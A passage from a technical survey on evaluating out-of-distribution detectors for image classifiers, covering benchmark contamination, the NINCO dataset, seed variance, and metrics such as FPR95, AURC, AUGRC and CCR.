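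Real detectors can score below this floor, but only by rejecting images that contain ID objects. In the 2026 results from Rozumnyi and colleagues given earlier, the lowest FPR95 on SSB-hard was 33.1%. That detector accepted at most about 80% of the images with ID objects, even if it rejected every truly OOD image.

A detector can therefore score better on this test by missing known objects. Suppose that one detector accepts 95% of the images with ID objects and 20% of the truly OOD images on SSB-hard, while another accepts 60% and 35%. The first is better on both, but its measured FPR95 is worse, at 51.2% against 45.4%. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to accept the image, which counts as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a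 squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that it rejected the image, which counts as correct.

Removing the contaminated images lowers FPR95 by $q\,(a - F)$, so a detector that separates the two kinds of image well improves the most. Bitterwolf and colleagues found this pattern with a vision transformer. On Species, cleaning lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points.

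Contamination also limits AUROC. If the mislabelled images score like other ID images, a perfect detector correctly orders only half of the pairs that contain one, and its AUROC is $1 - q/2$. For SSB-hard this is 79.2%. OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, so such a detector would average at most 89.6%, even with a perfect result on NINCO. This limit could be another reason for the slow progress on near-OOD data.

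The amount of contamination depends on what counts as ID. Some cases are plain errors, such as Places images labelled "hayfield" when ImageNet has a class "hay". In others, an ID object appears beside or behind the main one, such as a plate next to a table knife. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as ID if any ID object is visible, even in the background, whereas a rule based on the main object would leave the flying fox image OOD. Their rule suits a classifier that may name any object in the picture. If the classifier has to name the main object, accepting the flying fox as an orange is a mistake, and the percentages above are too high.

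### How NINCO was built

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking it by hand, because an automatic filter would have to solve the problem that the test set poses. Their dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 64 classes. Over half come from Species, and the rest come from collections of food, scenes and household objects, from ImageNet's larger parent dataset and from new web searches.

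The researchers first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. A class had to fall outside every keyword of every ImageNet class. The Sumatran orangutan failed because it is an orangutan, even though one of the keywords for ImageNet's orangutan class names only the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because it isn't a sea lion. The researchers then inspected every image, with a classifier's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They discarded an image if an in-distribution object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the intended object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

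Methods rank differently on NINCO than on the older datasets. For one vision transformer, ViM had the lowest average FPR on the older datasets, while the Mahalanobis score had the lowest on NINCO. Cleaning may not fully explain the difference, because NINCO also has different classes. Its creators chose them to be varied and difficult, and they acknowledge that it is impossible to randomly sample the concepts a system might encounter.

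The set is difficult because it includes classes that a model can confuse with its training classes. The transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often taking them for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. Because users have different needs, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every class.

### Artefacts and blank images

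Contamination is a particular risk when the OOD images come from the same source as the ID images, as with SSB-hard. When they come from a different source, a detector may score well by recognising the source rather than what the images show.

ODIN's evaluation included shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs, which Zhang and colleagues left out of OpenOOD v1.5 because they contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels across to 32 replaces each eight-by-eight block of pixels with a single pixel. If the program copies one pixel from the block and drops the other 63, instead of averaging all 64, it can leave jagged edges and false patterns. If the ID images lack these patterns, a score that responds to them will separate the two sets, even if both show the same objects.

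The maximum softmax probability accepted nearly half of the shrunken TinyImageNet images in the ODIN tests described earlier, so detecting them isn't trivial for every score. The artefacts mainly help scores that are sensitive to them. Passing some ID images through the same shrinking program would show whether their scores fall too. OpenOOD v1.5 reduces the problem by including in each near-OOD group a dataset from the same source as the ID data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection.

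A detector can also fail on images that seem too easy to be worth testing. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones that a broken or covered camera might produce. They matched the sizes and file formats to those of random ImageNet photographs so that a detector could not pick out the synthetic images by format. On a ConvNeXt network with extra pretraining, at 95% TPR, ViM had a lower average FPR on NINCO than the maximum softmax probability (41.5% compared with 47.2%). But ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while the softmax baseline rejected all of them.

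Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a synthetic test as failed if a detector accepts more than 10% of the test's images. They also suggest reporting the number of failures separately, because failures can be hard to see in an average.

### Tuning on the test data

Many scores have settings, and choosing them on the test images inflates the reported results. Zhang and colleagues cite several early methods, including ODIN, as examples of tuning on test data. ODIN's designers did tune on separate images, but these came from the same OOD dataset as the test images.

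OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation data. For CIFAR, the OOD part is 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the test data. For ImageNet, it is 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. The software tries each setting on the validation data, keeps the one with the best AUROC and uses it for all the OOD test sets.

Under these rules ODIN loses its advantage on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC is 82.9% on near-OOD data and 88.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 88.0% and 90.7% for the softmax baseline it was meant to improve. The stricter tuning can't explain all of this, because the network and the test images also differ from those in the ODIN paper. On ImageNet, ODIN still beats the baseline on far-OOD data, by 89.5% to 85.2%.

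The remedy is incomplete because the validation images come from new classes but not new sources. TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O supply both validation and test images, so a setting that happens to suit the look of either collection could still improve the test scores.

Some methods also train the network on OOD images. In the first version of OpenOOD, the classes of these images overlapped with those in the OOD test data, which Zhang and colleagues point out turned detection into ordinary classification. Version 1.5 keeps the classes apart, but similarity between the training and test images can still affect the scores. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an OOD image. For CIFAR-100, it reaches an AUROC of 88.3% on near-OOD data and 81.4% on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near-OOD result to the similarity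 between the method's OOD training images and TinyImageNet.

### Counting shifted images as in-distribution

So far, the ID test images have come from the same source as the training images. Full-spectrum evaluation adds images that show the known classes but look different from the training images. For ImageNet, OpenOOD v1.5 adds 10,000 images with distortions such as blur, 30,000 in other styles (ImageNet-R), and 10,000 newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2). These 50,000 images count as ID, as do the 45,000 ordinary test images.

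The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability falls from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD data and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD data. Most methods lose more than ten points on near-OOD data. MOS, which trains the network with its classes sorted into larger groups, loses the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The combined figure hides how badly the shifted images do. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the value for the mixture is a weighted average of the values for ordinary and shifted images. If $A$ is the near-OOD AUROC for the shifted images alone,

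$$0.608 = \frac{45{,}000 \times 0.760 + 50{,}000 \times A}{95{,}000},$$

which gives an $A$ of about 47%. The softmax score therefore ranks a drawing or a blurred photograph of a known object slightly below a near-OOD image on average. The size of the overall drop also depends on the mixture. With 10,000 shifted images of the same kinds instead of 50,000, the combined AUROC would be about 71%.

Zhang and colleagues, who made the earlier point that a blurry dog is still a dog, also argue that rejecting such images discards any ability the classifier has to cope with changed conditions. Li and colleagues raise the related concern that it has become popular to develop detection procedures for known benchmarks rather than models that generalise to natural shifts.

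The argument against counting shifted images as in-distribution is that accepting an image is useful only if the classifier can label it correctly. The network's accuracy falls from 76.2% on the ordinary images to 54.4% on the full mixture. If this is an average over all 95,000 images, the network classifies only about 35% of the shifted ones correctly. A detector that accepted 95% of the shifted images, as the full-spectrum test requires, would pass on mostly wrong answers for them. An operator may also want an alarm when images become blurred, because blur could mean that a lens needs cleaning.

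The case for acceptance is therefore strong for mild changes that the classifier can cope with, and weak for severe ones. Reporting results for each type and severity of shift would distinguish the two, which a pooled AUROC can't do. Better training helps with both problems. AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised the full-spectrum accuracy to 57.5%. It also raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE from 61.2% to 69.7%. SHE is a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class.

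### Retraining can change the ranking

A fixed test set doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either, because the scores depend on details of the network that papers often leave out. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained three public implementations of a ResNet with 101 or 110 layers on CIFAR-10. With house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC of the maximum logit ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%. Szyc and colleagues also give the share of OOD images that each score rejected at a TPR of 95%, from which these FPR95s follow:

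| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 94.5% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Nearest neighbour | 47.9% | **42.4%** | 64.0% |
| Mahalanobis | **46.3%** | 50.1% | 61.1% |
| Local outlier factor (cosine) | 58.0% | 56.3% | **46.9%** |
| Maximum logit | 59.9% | 81.3% | 81.0% |

The local outlier factor compares how sparse the training data are around an input and around its neighbours. For each version, a different one of the seven scores tested performs best (in bold), although the classifiers' accuracies differ by less than two points.

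The random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, had an even larger effect. Szyc and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but the nearest-neighbour score's AUROC on house numbers differed by 50 points between the best and worst runs, and its rank among the detection methods ranged from first to last. This AUROC had a standard deviation of 14.9 points, so estimating its mean with a standard error of one point would take about 220 trained networks. Estimating the mean AUROC of the maximum softmax probability equally precisely would take only two, because its standard deviation was 1.1 points.

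By comparison, the choice of test images within a dataset hardly mattered. Szyc and colleagues drew 100 random samples of 10,000 OOD images, and the AUROCs varied by about one point. A large test set can therefore make the sampling error very small but still give little evidence of how the method would do on a retrained network.

Their explanation is that the classifier needs only the boundaries between classes, which stay fairly stable from run to run. Feature-based scores need to estimate where each class lies in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, using 5,000 images per class. This explanation fits the image results but not the text results. Across eight runs of the language model BERT on news articles, the maximum softmax probability was the least stable score, with a range of 36 points, while the Mahalanobis score had a range of 8.

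Some results are more stable across runs. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the energy score ranked first in all ten ResNet runs, the maximum logit second and the maximum softmax probability third. In OpenOOD v1.5, the nearest-neighbour score's average AUROCs for CIFAR-10 had standard deviations of only 0.1 to 0.2 points over three runs. That benchmark used a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, and averaged over several OOD datasets. The 50-point range therefore shows how much scores can vary, but it is a poor estimate of how much they usually do. OpenOOD's ImageNet results come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the scores would change with another seed.

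Szyc and colleagues recommend that papers report all relevant training details, repeat the training several times and give confidence intervals. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of compute for large networks.

### Cross-validation with two kinds of data

DCV-ROOD is a proposal from 2025 for getting a reliable estimate from fewer training runs. It adapts cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into parts, called folds, and let each fold serve as the test set once:

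1. Divide the ID images into folds so that each fold has the same mix of classes.
2. Divide the OOD images by class, with all images of a class in the same fold.
3. Train the network on all ID folds but one. A method that uses OOD images in training also gets the corresponding OOD folds.
4. Test on the ID and OOD folds left out, then repeat until every fold has served as the test set.

The second step keeps classes used in training out of the "unknown" test data. If the classes belong to larger groups, such as dog breeds within canines, the procedure takes some OOD classes from every group. Otherwise the ID data might consist of mammals and the OOD data of birds, which would make the test too easy.

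To check the procedure, the researchers compared eight detection methods over 100 repetitions with random splits and noted which pairs of methods differed significantly. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. For the share of OOD images caught at a 5% false alarm rate, the cross-validation detected each of these differences in an average of 9.8 of the ten runs. Pairs of methods with no significant difference in the 100 repetitions showed a significant difference in 2 of the ten runs. With five folds, each run needs five trained networks for a pair of datasets instead of 100.

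This is good evidence that the procedure reproduces the result of many repetitions on the same datasets. It can't show that the result carries over to other OOD data, and the paper's own figures give a reason for doubt. These are FPR95s of the energy score from the 100 repetitions, before and after outlier exposure on other classes of the same OOD dataset:

| ID data | OOD data | Without OOD training | With OOD training |
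|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 67.0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 42.6% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits | 83.6% | 3.0% |

The test classes were new in every row, but training almost solved the problem only where the ID and OOD images came from different sources. As with Lee and Kang's fitted detectors, the network probably learned to recognise the source of the OOD images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 differ little in source. Testing on whole datasets kept out of training, as Lee and Kang did, would check this.

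## Counting the classifier's own mistakes

The metrics so far don't account for whether the classifier's predictions are right. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf as a husky, with low confidence, and both are known classes. Rejecting the photograph would prevent a wrong answer, but the rejection counts as an error because the photograph is ID. If the detector accepts it, the metrics count a true positive even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

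Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that this contradicts the purpose that most papers on OOD detection give, which is to catch a classifier's wrong predictions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, make the same objection. The usual metrics and this purpose agree on only two of four cases:

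| Input | What the usual metrics reward | What prevents wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| ID, classified correctly | accepting it | accepting it |
| ID, misclassified | accepting it | rejecting it |
| Known class, covariate-shifted | depends on the benchmark | accepting it if the prediction is right, rejecting it if wrong |
| Unknown class | rejecting it | rejecting it |

The conflict is larger when the classifier is less accurate. If it misclassifies 24 of every 100 ID inputs, a detector with a TPR of 95% can reject at most five of those errors, so at least 19 of the 95 accepted predictions, or 20%, are wrong, however good the score is.

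### Failure detection and the risk-coverage curve

In failure detection, the detector is meant to flag the classifier's wrong predictions. An input from an unknown class always counts as a failure, while an ID or covariate-shifted input counts as one only if the classifier gets it wrong.

A simple metric for this task is the failure AUROC, the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher score than a random wrong one. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore which inputs are failures, so a method can raise this metric by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes that are hard to detect, with a failure AUROC of 70%. A modified version makes the same 10 mistakes and 90 new ones, which have such low scores that their failure AUROC is 99%. The overall figure rises to about 96%, although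 the classifier now makes ten times as many mistakes.

The risk-coverage curve takes the number of mistakes into account. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the detector accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on the accepted inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the definition

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\big]},$$

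where $g(x)$ is 1 if the detector accepts $x$ and 0 if it rejects it. The loss $\ell$ is usually 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, which makes selective risk the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage is the AURC, and lower is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a variant, the AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all inputs instead of accepted inputs. Take five inputs, ranked from most to least confident:

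| Inputs accepted | Last one accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID, right | 20% | 0/1 | 0/5 |
| 2 | ID, wrong | 40% | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | ID, right | 60% | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | ID, right | 80% | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | unknown class | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The AURC is the mean of the selective risks, 0.297. For the AUGRC, joining the points with straight lines from zero coverage and zero risk gives an area of 0.16. The same value follows from a formula that Traub and colleagues derive, in which $a$ is the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right:

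$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{failure AUROC})\, a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

Here $a$ is 0.6 and the failure AUROC is 4/6, so each term is 0.08. A perfect ranking would leave just the second term, which only a better classifier or fewer inputs from unknown classes can lower.

The AUGRC also has a direct meaning. It is half the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the one with the higher score is a failure. (Traub and colleagues leave out the "half", but their formula implies it.)

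The two areas weight mistakes differently. Suppose a wrong prediction swaps places with the correct one just above it, moving from rank $k+1$ to rank $k$ among $N$ inputs. This raises the AURC by $1/(kN)$ and the AUGRC by $1/N^2$. With 1,000 inputs, moving a mistake from second place to first raises the AURC by 0.001, while moving one from last place to second to last raises it by about a thousandth of that. Both moves raise the AUGRC by the same amount.

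Traub and colleagues give a real example with two methods on CIFAR-10. One had both the more accurate classifier and the better failure AUROC, but the other had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of very confident mistakes among 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

This is a good reason to prefer AUGRC for general comparisons, especially when the labels contain errors. But confident mistakes do the most harm in a system that accepts only the most confident tenth of its predictions, so the selective risk at 10% coverage is more informative there than either area.

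Both areas also depend on the share of failures in the test set, as AUPR does. If half of the inputs are from unknown classes and the classifier makes no other mistakes, even a perfect score has an AURC of $0.5 + 0.5\ln 0.5$, or 0.153. If only a tenth of the inputs are from unknown classes, the AURC of a perfect score is 0.005.

### The softmax baseline against newer scores

Jaeger and colleagues used AURC to compare methods from four fields that had mostly tested them separately: OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. They trained networks on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. The tests covered ordinary images, new subtypes of known classes, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and unknown classes.

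No method beat the maximum softmax probability across this range. The baseline, either alone or averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off, was best or close to best on everything except unknown classes. These are some of the results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with AURC multiplied by 1,000:

| Test data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
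| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| With CIFAR-100 as unknown classes | 192 | 185 |
| With TinyImageNet as unknown classes | 208 | 185 |
| With house numbers as unknown classes | 404 | 410 |

The Mahalanobis score does better on two of the three tests with unknown classes but is clearly worse at finding the classifier's mistakes on known classes. The difference between 192 and 185 also matters more than it looks. Even a perfect score would have an AURC of about 153 if half of the inputs were failures, so only 39 of the 192 points are avoidable.

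On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the baseline's AURC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers but 3.48 with the usual 32-bit numbers, which rounded most of the top probabilities to exactly 1. The 32-bit result would have made the Mahalanobis score look more than twice as good as the baseline, when it is actually worse.

The comparison dates from 2022 and doesn't include many later scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tested 22 scores, including several newer ones. They used a small convolutional network (VGG-13) trained in three ways and a fine-tuned vision transformer, each on four ID datasets. They divided the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the ID data in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

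Scores based on softmax probabilities were again the best at finding misclassified ID images on both types of network, but they mostly lost their lead on unknown classes. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the OOD data got further from the ID data. On the transformer, the best scores were mainly those that measure the error in reconstructing an input's features from a few main directions in feature space. Both studies therefore suggest that a score chosen for one task may be a poor choice for the other.

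#### Does FPR95 pick different winners?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also checked whether the choice of metric changes the result. They used 48 settings, combining four training setups, four ID datasets and three OOD groups. In each setting, the top group by each metric was the best score and those that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from it. In the revised paper, the score with the best AUGRC was also in the top group by FPR95 in 83% of settings. The top groups had an average of 4.1 scores by FPR95 and 2.5 by AUGRC.

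The agreement is well above chance, since a random group of 4.1 of the 20 scores would contain the AUGRC winner only about a fifth of the time. The researchers conclude that using FPR95 mostly produces more winners, not different ones, probably because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and is therefore noisier.

The researchers tuned the scores for AUGRC, so tuning for FPR95 might have produced other winners. They also didn't correct the tests for the large number of pairs compared. A correction could add members to the AUGRC groups but not remove any, so the average of 2.5 may overstate how well AUGRC separates the scores.

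### A threshold based on correct predictions

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, still measure FPR at a fixed TPR but change which inputs the detector should accept. An input counts as positive if the deployed classifier gets it right, and negative otherwise. The same photograph can be positive for one network and negative for another, so they call their approach model-specific. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs rather than 95% of all ID inputs.

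This is easy because the validation data have labels. The designer drops the misclassified validation inputs and applies the quantile rule to the rest. The conformal guarantee then covers new ID inputs that the classifier classifies correctly.

Misclassified inputs tend to score lower, so leaving them out raises the threshold. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of ID inputs, and the scores of those inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of the other 20% have mean −2 and the same standard deviation. The OOD scores have mean −3 and standard deviation 2, as in the running example.

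| | 95% of all ID inputs accepted | 95% of correctly classified ID inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −2.72 | −1.645 |
| Correctly classified ID inputs accepted | 99.7% | 95% |
| Misclassified ID inputs accepted | 76% | 36% |
| OOD inputs accepted | 44% | 25% |
| All ID inputs rejected | 5% | 17% |

The model-specific threshold lets through far fewer mistakes and OOD inputs. But the score is the same, and the fallback has to handle more than three times as many ID inputs. An FPR of 25% with this threshold is not an improvement on 44% with the conventional one.

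The change helps some scores more than others. Averly and Chao tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several scores, including the softmax baseline and GradNorm, which measures how strongly an input would change the weights of the last layer in training. The shares of OOD images accepted were:

| OOD data | Softmax, conventional | Softmax, model-specific | GradNorm, conventional | GradNorm, model-specific |
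|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 52.8% | 29.6% | 27.0% | 23.7% |
| SUN | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.3% | 33.8% |
| SSB-hard | 84.5% | 65.2% | 80.1% | 76.5% |

GradNorm is better than the softmax baseline on all three datasets with the conventional threshold, but the baseline is better on SSB-hard with the model-specific threshold. The baseline gives misclassified images low scores, so it needs a low threshold if it has to accept most of them. GradNorm hardly separates misclassified ID images from correctly classified ones, and at the model-specific threshold it accepted 89.6% of the misclassified images, compared with 61.7% for the baseline.

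Zhu and colleagues found a larger reversal with the same two scores on a ResNet-50 and four OOD datasets. Averaged over these datasets, the baseline's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all ID images counted as in-distribution, but 16.6 points better when only correctly classified ones did. In Averly and Chao's results for the same four datasets, the baseline is still worse on average after this change, by 9 points instead of 28. Zhu and colleagues may have counted the misclassified images as inputs to reject, which would favour the baseline further, while Averly and Chao report them separately.

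A threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions on ordinary images doesn't do so on shifted ones. ImageNet-R shows known classes in forms such as drawings and toys, and the ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of its images correctly. With the softmax baseline, the detector accepted 85.8% of the correctly classified images and 34.2% of the misclassified ones, so about 41% of the predictions it accepted were wrong.

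### Measuring both tasks at once

Another option is a single measure of classification and detection together. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, require a model to classify ID images correctly as well as to recognize OOD ones. The correct classification rate at a fixed FPR measures both. It sets the threshold so that the detector accepts a given share of OOD inputs, such as 10%, and reports

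$$\text{CCR} = \frac{\text{ID inputs accepted and classified correctly}}{\text{all ID inputs}}.$$

In the example with an 80% accurate classifier, the threshold for an FPR of 10% is −0.44. The detector then accepts 67% of the correctly classified inputs, so the CCR is $0.8 \times 0.67$, or 54%. The CCR cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

The CCR rewards useful answers but doesn't penalize wrong answers on ID inputs, so two systems with a CCR of 54% can differ greatly in how many misclassified inputs they accept. Like the OOD-positive FPR95, the CCR uses a different threshold for each OOD dataset.

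A combined measure can also penalize each kind of mistake. Selective classification lets a model abstain on uncertain inputs, which traditionally are all ID. In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) study the version that includes OOD inputs and find that naively using existing methods from selective classification or OOD detection may be inadequate.

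Extending the earlier cost calculation shows why. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the classifier is wrong on $x$ if $x$ is ID, and let $c_W$ be the cost of accepting such a mistake. As before, $\pi$ is the OOD share and $c_A$ the cost of accepting an OOD input, while $c_R$ is now the cost of sending any ID input to the fallback. Accepting $x$ contributes $\pi\, c_A\, p_{\text{OOD}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, c_W\, e(x)\, p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ to the average cost, and rejecting it contributes $(1-\pi)\, c_R\, p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

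$$c_W\, e(x) + \frac{\pi\, c_A}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)} < c_R.$$

The first term measures doubt between known classes, and the second measures unfamiliarity. With an OOD share of 1%, $c_R = 1$, $c_W = 5$ and $c_A = 99$, the rule for accepting an input becomes $5\,e(x) + p_{\text{OOD}}(x)/p_{\text{ID}}(x) < 1$. If an input has a 15% chance of misclassification and a density ratio of 0.4, the sum is $0.75 + 0.4 = 1.15$, so the system should reject it. A detector that used only one of the terms would accept it, since each is below 1.

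### Why keep OOD detection separate?

Errors on known classes and inputs from unknown classes can call for different responses. This is a reason not to replace OOD detection entirely with failure detection, even if the aim is to prevent wrong answers. When a scan is hard to assign to one of two known diseases, a second opinion or a sharper scan may settle the diagnosis. When a scan shows a disease that the classifier has no class for, someone may need to add the class and retrain. The hospital can't determine from a single "failure" flag which response is needed. An ordinary OOD score with a threshold has the same limitation unless it separates unknown classes from hard known ones.

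A combined metric can also make it unclear whether a system needs a better detection score or a better classifier. A CCR of 60% could come from a classifier with 90% accuracy whose detector accepts two thirds of its correct predictions, or from one with 62.5% accuracy whose detector accepts 96% of them.

A combined metric can hide poor detection of rare OOD inputs. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs are OOD and the classifier gets 20% of the other 990 wrong. Only 10 of the 208 failures are then OOD inputs. A detector could miss all 10 with little effect on its AUGRC, even if they were the most dangerous mistakes.

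Critics of the usual metrics accept part of this argument. Jaeger and colleagues leave out misclassified ID inputs when they test on unknown classes, because counting those inputs as failures would take some of the focus away from new classes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also leave them out and test misclassification detection separately. Averly and Chao report a separate result for each case in their scheme.

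Leaving out the misclassified inputs removes the contradiction without merging the two tasks, and it seems the best default for a paper about unknown classes. But two networks with different accuracies are then compared on different ID images, so a paper should give each network's accuracy and the share of its mistakes that the detector accepts. It should also state whether the 95% TPR is measured on all ID inputs or only on correctly classified ones.

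### OOD detection and model ignorance

Researchers also use OOD detection to test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data can reduce. The rest, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the data itself, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell a cat from a dog.

Paplhám and colleagues argue that good OOD detection doesn't show that such an estimate is good. Many standard measures of epistemic uncertainty estimate the regret, which is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor:

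$$\text{regret}(x) = \text{risk of the model at } x - \text{lowest possible risk at } x.$$

The likelihood ratio, the best score for OOD detection, doesn't depend on the model's predictions or on the loss. If a classifier correctly labels a drawing of a dog, its regret can be zero even though the drawing is very unlike the training data.

Unknown classes are an even clearer example. A predictor that can only name known classes is wrong on every input from an unknown class, and so is the best possible predictor of this kind. With a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, both have a risk of 1, so the regret is zero even though a detector should reject the input.

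Selective classification requires another score. To minimize the risk on accepted inputs, a system should reject those with the highest total risk, whether it comes from the model's ignorance or from uncertainty in the data. To minimize regret, it should reject those with the highest reducible risk. A photograph too blurred for any classifier to label reliably is a good candidate for rejection under the first aim but not the second.

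Measuring regret requires the probability of each label, which datasets with one label per image don't provide. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which many people had labelled each input, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. They compared 14 methods, and some that ranked at the top on one task ranked at the bottom on another. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with repeated labels, the ranking by regret was largely different from the ranking by OOD detection, though each task's ranking was stable across training runs. The probabilities are approximate because people can share misconceptions, but the theoretical argument doesn't depend on the human labels.
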